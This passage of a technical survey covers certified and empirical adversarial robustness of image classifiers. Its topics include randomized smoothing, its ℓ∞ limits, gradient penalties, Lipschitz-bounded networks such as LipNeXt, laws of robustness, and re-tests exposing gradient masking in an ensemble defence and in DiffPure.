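| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 64% (79%) |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 56% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 40% (68%) |
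| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) | 29% (68%) |

The pretrained diffusion model helps least at a radius of 3, where an older method without a denoiser had reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very heavy, the model generates content that was not in the original input.

The last column probably has the best published results at most of these radii, but they come from only 100 test images, so a score of 64% has a standard error of almost five points. In the same experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary random noise scored 1 to 7 points lower at these radii.

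On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6% of images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 42.8% for fine-tuning on random noise with the same classifier. At a radius of 0.5 they certified 62.8%, slightly less than Carlini and colleagues did with a transformer.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

These radii are in ℓ2, while most results for adversarial training are in ℓ∞. An attacker who shifts each of d input values by ε makes a change of ℓ2 length ε√d. To cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ℓ2 radius must therefore be about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and about 12.2 on a 224 by 224 colour image.

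The ImageNet radii in the table are all far below 12.2. A radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to a third of a brightness level, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. A radius of 3 guarantees robustness to changes of about two levels. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying a radius of 12.2 would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

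Larger images can tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Averaging each 7 by 7 block of a 224 by 224 image gives a 32 by 32 image and divides the noise by 7, from 3.2 to 0.46. A base classifier that averages first could therefore certify the large image at a radius of 12.2 whenever it can certify the small one at 1.7. But averaging would remove all the fine detail, and certifying even CIFAR-10 images at 1.7 is difficult, since fewer than half are certified at 1.0.

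### Other kinds of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms as Gaussian noise suits ℓ2. They were right about ℓ1. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 1 with uniform noise, compared with 40% for an earlier method with Laplace noise. For ℓ∞, three theoretical papers from February 2020 show that changing the noise doesn't remove the factor of √d.

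*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently for each number in the image from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. If the base classifier uses only the sum of the numbers, the noise mostly cancels, as with the linear classifier of ±1 weights, and the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every number moves the sum by εd, so an ε of a few times σ/√d is enough to change the majority answer.

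A certificate based only on the vote has to hold for this classifier too. For two classes, this means that no such noise can certify an ℓ∞ radius above

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2d(1-p)}}$$

For σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and an image of ImageNet size, this limit is 2.3 brightness levels. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76 levels, so no replacement could improve on it by more than a factor of three. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation can't certify more than 0.003 levels, because its limit shrinks as 1/d rather than 1/√d.

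The same limit applies to noise that is correlated between pixels. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) considers any noise distribution whose guarantee holds for every base classifier once the winning class leads by more than a fixed amount. The distribution must stay nearly the same after any shift the attacker can make, and the paper proves that this requires the variance in at least 99% of the pixels to grow in proportion to the dimension d. Certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius is therefore close to optimal.

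This theorem describes how fast the noise must grow, but it is less useful as a lower bound on the noise at current image sizes. For a budget of 8/255, ImageNet-sized images and a vote of 99% to 1%, its constants give a minimum average standard deviation of only about 0.06, whereas Gaussian smoothing needs 5.2.

Yang, Duan and colleagues also let the noise depend on the image. They assume only that after smoothing, some classifier can still distinguish any two inputs at least 1 apart. Their result covers two-class problems where the vote exceeds one half only slightly, relative to how well such inputs can be distinguished. In that case, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, and the largest ℓ2 radius can't grow with d.

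All three results limit what a vote can prove, but they don't show that smoothed networks are fragile. A network that depends only on the sum of the pixels would be useless for recognizing objects, but the vote alone can't rule it out. A method could prove a larger radius by collecting more information about the base classifier. Yang, Duan and colleagues mention one that does this with about 100 times as much computation. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) points to two other methods, reducing the dimension of the images and sampling from a second noise distribution. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower-dimensional spaces, to get better ℓ2 certificates for large images.

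### Resisting random noise is much easier

Without the vote, accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods on both. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the share of random changes that leave a correctly classified image correctly classified, when the noise moves each value by up to 0.03 (about eight levels) or 0.12:

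| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Random noise, 0.03 | Random noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Worst of several noise samples | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% |

The ordinary network resists nearly all random changes of eight levels, but AutoAttack fools it on every image. Training on the worst of several noise samples gave 41.79% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 0% under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking.

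Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training brings robustness to random noise "for free" and usually beats training designed for it. But their noise scores leave out images that the network misclassifies without noise, and adversarially trained networks misclassify more of these clean images. If those images count as failures, the network trained on uniform noise is right about 93% of the time at a noise level of 0.03, and the PGD-trained network about 84%.

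At 0.12 the PGD network does better, at about 80% compared with 66%. But a network trained on Gaussian noise matches it, with 93.32% clean accuracy and 85.32% resistance to uniform noise of that size, which multiply to about 80%. If random noise is the only concern, training on a suitable kind of noise therefore seems at least as good as PGD training on this dataset, and it took a tenth of the time per epoch.

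Smoothing can turn accuracy under noise into a worst-case guarantee, but the certified radius is small when the noise is small. If 99% of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03 get the same label, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.07. On CIFAR-10, this covers ℓ∞ changes of up to a third of a brightness level. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, not to a single pass through the same network.

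## Limiting how fast the output can change: gradient penalties and Lipschitz-bounded networks

In randomized smoothing, averaging over noise keeps the vote shares from changing quickly when the input changes. An ordinary network's scores have no such limit, and they change faster as images get larger. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, traced this effect to the random weights that training starts from.

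### Gradients that grow with the image

As with a linear classifier, an attacker who can change each input value by up to ε can raise the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient with respect to the input.

A unit with d inputs usually starts with random weights of variance 1/d, which keeps its output at about the same size whatever d is. Each weight is then about 1/√d in size, so the absolute values of all d weights add up to about √d. With Gaussian weights, the sum is about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image and 310 for an ImageNet photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d, because their argument didn't allow for weights that shrink as d rises.

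Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that gradients also grow as √d in deep fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof assumes independent random weights, so it applies only before training. It also doesn't cover residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. Smaller starting weights would reduce the gradients, but in a deep network the signal would fade before it reached the output.

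To test how training affects this growth, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds no information. After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Stronger PGD training weakened this dependence, at first with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy had begun to fall by the time the dependence disappeared.

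These tests used changes of only 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of a brightness level, so little can be learned from them about robustness to the larger changes usually tested. In a similar test on photographs of 12 kinds of object, PGD training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness on the full-size 256-pixel images than on shrunken copies.

### Penalizing the gradient

If steep gradients make a network fragile, an obvious remedy is to add them to the training loss:

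$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1$$

Updating the weights with a gradient penalty requires differentiating the gradient with respect to the input, which takes a second backward pass. Drucker and LeCun introduced this technique, called double backpropagation, in 1991 to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs.

For small changes, the penalty is nearly the same as one-step adversarial training. The attack raises the loss by about ε‖∇L‖₁, so averaging the loss over the original and the attacked image gives the original loss plus half that amount. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, a little over one brightness level. Gradient penalties, one-step training and PGD training gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

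Differences appear at larger budgets. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, penalized the square of the ℓ1 norm and attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with four methods, counting an image as robust only if all four failed:

| Training | Clean accuracy | At 2/255 | At 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
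| Gradient penalty | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| PGD at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| PGD at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

PGD training at 2/255 beat the penalty on all three measures of accuracy but took twice as long. The tests predate AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies may be too high. On ImageNet, a penalty on the ℓ2 norm raised the share of images with the right class among the network's top five guesses from 10% to 47% at 2/255. At 8/255, the share was still only 4%.

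Part of the speed comes from avoiding double backpropagation. Finlay and Oberman take a short step h in the direction of the gradient and measure how much the loss rises per unit of distance. For a smooth loss, this rate is roughly the slope plus h/2 times the curvature in that direction. Penalizing the square of this rate therefore discourages sharp bends as well as steep slopes, but only along that one direction.

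Gradient penalties later came much closer to adversarial training on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on unaltered images with an ℓ1 gradient penalty. They compared it with the same network trained against a three-step PGD attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
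|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty takes five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for PGD training and two for ordinary training. It uses nearly 40% less computation than PGD training but scores 4.5 points lower at the standard budget. PGD training might lead by more at 1/255 and 2/255 if it had used those budgets in training.

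The gradient penalty works much better with some activation functions than with others. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, clean accuracy dropped sharply and robust accuracy hardly rose. After they replaced the ReLUs with GELUs, which have a similar shape but no sharp corner, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training. This is probably because a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within a piece, so its value at the image carries no information about a steep piece nearby. In a smooth network, the gradient starts to change before the loss becomes steep.

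The gradient penalty acts only at the training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, gradients shrank on training images but grew on test images, and that the difference was greater for larger images.

### A small slope and a nearby boundary

A small gradient at an image does not guarantee a large margin, as the gradient-based margin estimates showed. A guarantee also has to limit how much the slope can change on the way to the boundary. Let g be the logit gap at a correctly classified image, and let ω(ε) be the most by which the gap can fall below its straight-line prediction within distance ε. Finlay and Oberman proved that the margin is at least ε if

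$$\frac{g-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla g\|_*}\ge\varepsilon$$

In the earlier example, where the logit gap is 2 − 0.1δ − 1.9δ², ω(ε) is 1.9ε². The condition therefore holds only up to ε = 1, which is the true margin.

Nobody can calculate ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling, and on some images an attack succeeded within a distance their estimate implied was safe.

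In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe a standard ResNet-56 that classified a CIFAR-10 image with a logit gap of 10.2. The gap fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of nearly 150 per unit of distance.

### From layers to a certificate

A Lipschitz constant limits the slope everywhere. If a network has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of L, then a change of length r to the image moves the list of logits by at most Lr. The gap between two logits closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2 times the distance that the list moves. No change shorter than

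$$R=\frac{\text{logit gap}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can therefore alter the prediction. With L = 1, a gap of 0.4 certifies a radius of about 0.28, or 72/255. Like the smoothing radius, R is a lower bound on the margin, but it takes a single pass through the network and leaves no chance of sampling error. The prediction may still be wrong, in which case the network is certain to stay wrong throughout that radius.

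Every network made of standard layers, apart from attention layers, has a Lipschitz constant, but it is difficult to find a useful upper bound on it. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6, so the product of the layers' constants is a bound for the whole network. But this product can grow quickly with depth. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 3,300, and a logit gap of 10 then certifies a radius of only 0.002.

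The bound is often far too high, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the two layers' constants is 4.

Spectral normalization divides each layer's weights by the layer's largest stretching factor, so that every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In the example, the first layer would then keep one coordinate and shrink the other to a quarter, and the second would do the reverse. The product of the layers' constants is now 1, but together the layers shrink every distance to a quarter, so the bound is still four times too high. The normalization also shrinks the gaps between logits.

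An orthogonal matrix avoids this by preserving every distance, as a rotation does. A stack of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which the product bound matches exactly. The activation functions between the layers can still shrink distances. For example, a ReLU never stretches distances, but it maps all negative values to zero, which erases the differences between them.

### How LipNeXt stays within the bound

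LipNeXt, the network described in *LipNeXt*, has up to 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. It divides the image into a grid of positions, each with a long list of values called channels. Each block of the network does three things:

1. It applies orthogonal matrices to the channels at every position.
2. It moves a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions.
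3. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

Reordering values preserves distances. The absolute value function never increases distances and, unlike a ReLU, has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

The shifts replace convolutions, which are hard to keep orthogonal. A single-channel convolution with a filter much smaller than the image can preserve all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. A 256-million-parameter version had 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the shifts and 62.2% without them. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, perhaps because the network then lost information about position.

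LipNeXt also has no attention layers, which transformers use to relate the patches of an image to each other. Attention multiplies the input by itself, so its slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Leaving out attention rules out transformers, the design behind several of the best results in adversarial training.

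An ordinary training step would make the matrices non-orthogonal. Many earlier methods trained unconstrained weights and computed an orthogonal matrix from them on every pass, which is slow. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. It approximates the rotation with the first few terms of a series. For the smallest steps, this approximation changes any vector's length by less than one part in a million, but the errors add up over training, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per epoch.

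Small errors like these matter because the certificate's proof holds for exact arithmetic, but computers round. Brau and colleagues note that because LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the process.

They also describe a more serious problem with the power method, the usual way to calculate a layer's largest stretching factor. Its estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Other researchers found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier certified method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the code had left uncertified.

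### Certified accuracy and its cost

A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't produce large certificates by itself, since the logit gaps could all be tiny. Training therefore also uses a large-margin loss, which penalizes gaps too small for the target radius.

The table shows *LipNeXt*'s results on CIFAR-10, along with an early orthogonal network from 2021, built with a formula called the Cayley transform, and LiResNet, a leading network from 2023. The last three columns give certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42:

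| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
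| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

When trained without generated images, the larger LipNeXt is more accurate on clean images than the smaller one but has lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which is a form of robust overfitting. Adding generated images to the training data raises certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 11.6 points. Doubling the model's size after that mostly improves clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy at this radius by less than one point.

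Adding training data also has diminishing returns. In CIFAR-10 experiments from 2025 that Brau and colleagues cite, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%.

These radii are small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of length 108/255 shifts each color value by about two brightness levels. Smoothing certifies more images at a larger radius. For example, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5.

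On ImageNet, the cost is much higher:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Target radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
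| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of BRONet, a 2025 network trained with generated images that has about 1/23 as many parameters. At a radius of 1, the gain over LiResNet is larger, about eight points. Tests on 400 ImageNet classes suggest that this gain comes at least partly from LipNeXt's size. Each doubling of the width roughly quadrupled the number of parameters and added between three and four points of certified accuracy. Making the network more than 32 blocks deep added almost nothing.

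The best adversarially trained networks have far higher accuracy under attack than Lipschitz-bounded networks can certify. The billion-parameter transformer of Wang, Li and colleagues kept 70.4% accuracy on ImageNet against ℓ2 changes of up to 2, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at half that radius. Certificates smaller than the true margins could account for at most 19 points of this 48-point difference, because LipNeXt's robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy of 41.0%. Much of the rest may come from training data, because the transformer learned from more than a billion web images.

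The Lipschitz limit alone doesn't lower clean accuracy. Dividing all the logits of any Lipschitz network by its constant gives a constant of 1 without changing any predictions. For two well-separated classes, the ideal score would be the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a constant of 1, makes no errors and certifies the full margin.

Clean accuracy falls because training requires large score gaps under the Lipschitz limit, and because the layers and training methods don't get close to the ideal score function. The two LipNeXt results on ImageNet fit this explanation. Both networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but clean accuracy is 16 percentage points lower for the one trained for a radius of 1 than for the one trained for 36/255.

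### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Some of LipNeXt's gains from size may reflect a general limit on small networks. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting n noisy labels in d dimensions with a smooth function takes on the order of nd parameters, although about n are enough for a fit that need not be smooth. For a function with p parameters that fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow, the Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

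$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. Inputs are scaled so that typical distances between them are about 1. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, nd is about 154 million. If the images met the theorem's conditions, a network with 1.54 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of order 10, while one with 154 million might have a constant of order 1.

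The proof works by counting the different functions the network can represent. Suppose the inputs have random labels of +1 or −1. In high dimension, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it can't be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. The probability that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

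The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration of measure, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.
- The labels contain noise that the inputs can't predict.
- The function changes smoothly with its parameters, and no parameter is extremely large.

Real images may not satisfy the first assumption in their full pixel dimension. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds with a smaller effective dimension, which they use to estimate nd at 1 to 10 million for MNIST. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the largest LipNeXt has. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative.

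*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without isoperimetry, the lower bound weakens to √(n/p), so about n parameters could be enough for a smooth fit. It also proves that no number of parameters allows a smooth fit when the number of points in a bounded space is more than exponential in the dimension, because the points are so crowded that some close neighbours have different noisy labels. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later versions of the law cover common classification losses.

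The law allows a large network to fit the training labels smoothly, but it doesn't show how to train such a network or guarantee accuracy on attacked test images. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained without generated images has more parameters than CIFAR-10's full nd, yet it certifies only 43.3% of test images at 108/255. The law's conclusion also doesn't apply to a small network that doesn't fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping to avoid fitting the noise, and Rice and colleagues had already found that early stopping helps in practice.

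*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for classifiers that uses the average margin, because rescaling the logits changes the Lipschitz constant but not the margins. Under similar assumptions, a classifier with p parameters that fits noisy labels on n training examples has an average margin at most of order √(p/(nd)), as long as this is above a small floor that depends on the dimension d. With about as many parameters as training examples, the average margin is at most of order 1/√d. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average margins.

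### Refusing inputs that could have been attacked

Lipschitz bounds can also help detect attacks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proposed refusing any input that an attacker could have pushed across the decision boundary (*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, October 2026).

Suppose the correct class has the highest logit at the original image, and the attacker can change the image by at most ε. Another class's logit can then exceed the correct class's by at most √2·L·ε. A detector that refuses every input with a logit gap of this size or less therefore catches every successful attack within the ε limit, even if the attacker knows how the detector works.

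The same rule also rejects unaltered images whose certified radius is ε or less. For the largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt and ε = 108/255, it would reject at least 37% of clean test images, counting only those that the network classifies correctly but can't certify.

For ordinary pretrained networks, the known bounds on the Lipschitz constant L are so large that the detector would refuse nearly every input. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues instead estimate L near each input by changing the input slightly and measuring how the logit gap responds. The estimate can be too low, so the guarantee covers only some attacks. On a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, their detectors refused every successful attack the researchers tried within the perturbation budget, but the guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of those attacks.

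The detectors reject few clean images when the perturbation budget is small. With ε = 0.1 on a vision transformer, one detected all the attacks and wrongly rejected 3.6% of clean images, while the best earlier detector without a guarantee detected 89.5% of attacks and rejected 11.2% of clean images. At ε = 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, one of the detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images on an ordinarily trained VGG16. Adversarial training of the VGG16 lowered this to 32.2%, and the detector still detected at least 99% of attacks.

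## A multi-resolution ensemble and what re-testing found

Proofs of robustness still cover only small changes, so researchers judge most defences by their accuracy under attack. This can greatly overstate robustness if the attack doesn't suit the defence. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robust accuracy close to the CIFAR-10 record for networks that had never trained on attacked images. Other researchers soon found that most of this robustness disappeared under a better test.

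### Many views of one image

The network receives a stack of four copies of each image, shrunk to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side and then enlarged to full size. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human eyes, which constantly make tiny movements and see sharply only at the centre. An attacker has to fool the network on all the copies at once, and the coarse ones lose most of the fine detail.

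The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a linear classifier to each layer of a ResNet-152. When an attack made the final layer classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on most earlier layers were still correct. Attacks on early layers also had little effect on late ones. Combining the layers' predictions should therefore force an attacker to fool many layers at once.

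In a plain average, one badly fooled layer could outweigh the rest, so the ensemble combines its layers with a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across layers, and takes the median score for each class. Suppose three layers give cat and dog the logits (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 20). The averages are 3 for cat and 8.7 for dog, so dog wins. After the subtractions, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0), with medians of 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so cat wins. For layers of a single network, which differ in quality, CrossMax takes the third-highest score instead of the median.

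The best results came from combining three such networks:

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Leaderboard record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 90.20% | 71.88% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 87.00% | 78.13% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 67.71% | 48.16% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 61.17% | 51.28% | 42.67% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so their standard error is about four points. The counting method also seems generous. On CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, only 37.32% of images survived both attacks in the version of AutoAttack for random defences. The 48.16% appears to be the share that the networks classified correctly when given the attacked images again with fresh noise.

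Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another reason for confidence. When they altered an image to raise its score for a class, the result often looked like that class to a person, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce changes that look like noise. They proposed that a classifier with this property will also be robust.

### The re-test and its bug

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single networks with the released code and no adversarial training. At a budget of 8/255, they measured robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, but only 10.9% and 13.6% under attacks adapted to the defence. They used 100 test images per dataset and averaged over ten runs, because the network's outputs vary with the noise.

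Two existing checks had shown that the original test was too weak. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, it was full of spikes, so its gradient at any one point was a poor guide. The spikes largely disappeared when they fixed the random noise. For the other check, they retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

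CrossMax also contributed to the problem by making vulnerable points harder to find without removing them. It sorts the scores and picks one per class, so the gradient reaches only the few layers whose scores were picked, and those layers change as the image changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had counted this shifting as a strength. Zhang and colleagues computed harmful changes on a copy of the network that used a plain average, then tried them on the real defence. On CIFAR-10, this lowered robust accuracy from 54.0% under ordinary PGD to 32.6%. Most of the remaining drop came from averaging over the noise and searching more thoroughly.

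The first version of the re-test, from November 2024, wrongly reported almost no remaining robustness. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to the projection step. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so changes could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and the 10.9% and 13.6% come from their corrected version. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

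Fort measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly bounded attack, with a stronger network that used all 54 of its layers. This figure is less than half of the original 48%, and Fort calls it preliminary.

Fort also argued that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, most of an audience shown an attacked picture of a house chose "road" from a short list of classes, as the network had. This was one of only two images, so the evidence is weak. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, attacks spoiled about 7% of the test images. Even if the share were as high here, it would explain little of the drop from 61.8% to 10.9%. Some of the changes that Zhang and colleagues found were easy to interpret, such as a cat turning into a dog, but others were not.

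Re-testing refuted the idea that interpretable changes indicate robustness, since this network produces interpretable changes but has little robustness. The multi-resolution approach is still useful for visualizing what a classifier has learned and for generating images with an ordinary pretrained network. The finding about intermediate layers also holds, but only for attacks that don't target those layers. Nobody outside the original team could re-test the adversarially trained versions, because neither the networks nor their training code was public. Their 78% and 51% figures come from the same AutoAttack test that proved unreliable for the simpler version.

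### How gradient masking arises

*REGroup* (2020) distinguishes three ways that defences can hide useful gradients. Vanishing gradients are too small to use and result from very large logits. Shattered gradients have been removed by an operation such as JPEG compression. Stochastic gradients contain random noise, caused by random changes to the input.

Masking can also arise without any of these. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in a fully differentiable network after a small convolutional network was added in front. Talluri cites another form, imbalanced gradients, in which one part of the attacker's loss dominates the rest. An attack designed for imbalanced gradients did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

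Many defences have been overestimated. According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of nine defence papers at the 2018 ICLR conference, a leading venue for machine learning, relied on gradient masking. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured lower robustness than had been reported for nearly all the networks they re-tested. Zhang and colleagues broke the multi-resolution ensemble with existing techniques, and point out that most of its parts, including random transformations and the use of internal layers, resemble earlier defences that had failed.

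### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, which adds noise to an incoming image, removes it step by step with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The paper proves that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. But too much noise erases the object, so there must be enough to drown out the attack while leaving the object recognizable. Unlike denoised smoothing, DiffPure classifies a single cleaned copy and doesn't guarantee that the prediction is robust.

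Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five points more than the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. Computing the gradient was the hard part, because cleaning an image takes dozens of passes through the diffusion model and keeping them all in memory was impractical. Nie and colleagues instead reconstructed the gradient with a numerical method.

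Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced this reconstruction with gradients computed directly through a shorter version of the cleaning process. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 46.84% under PGD averaged over the noise. It was 63.60% under AutoAttack with the same gradients, so the standard test was much weaker here. *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients and reached nearly the same result, 45.83%.

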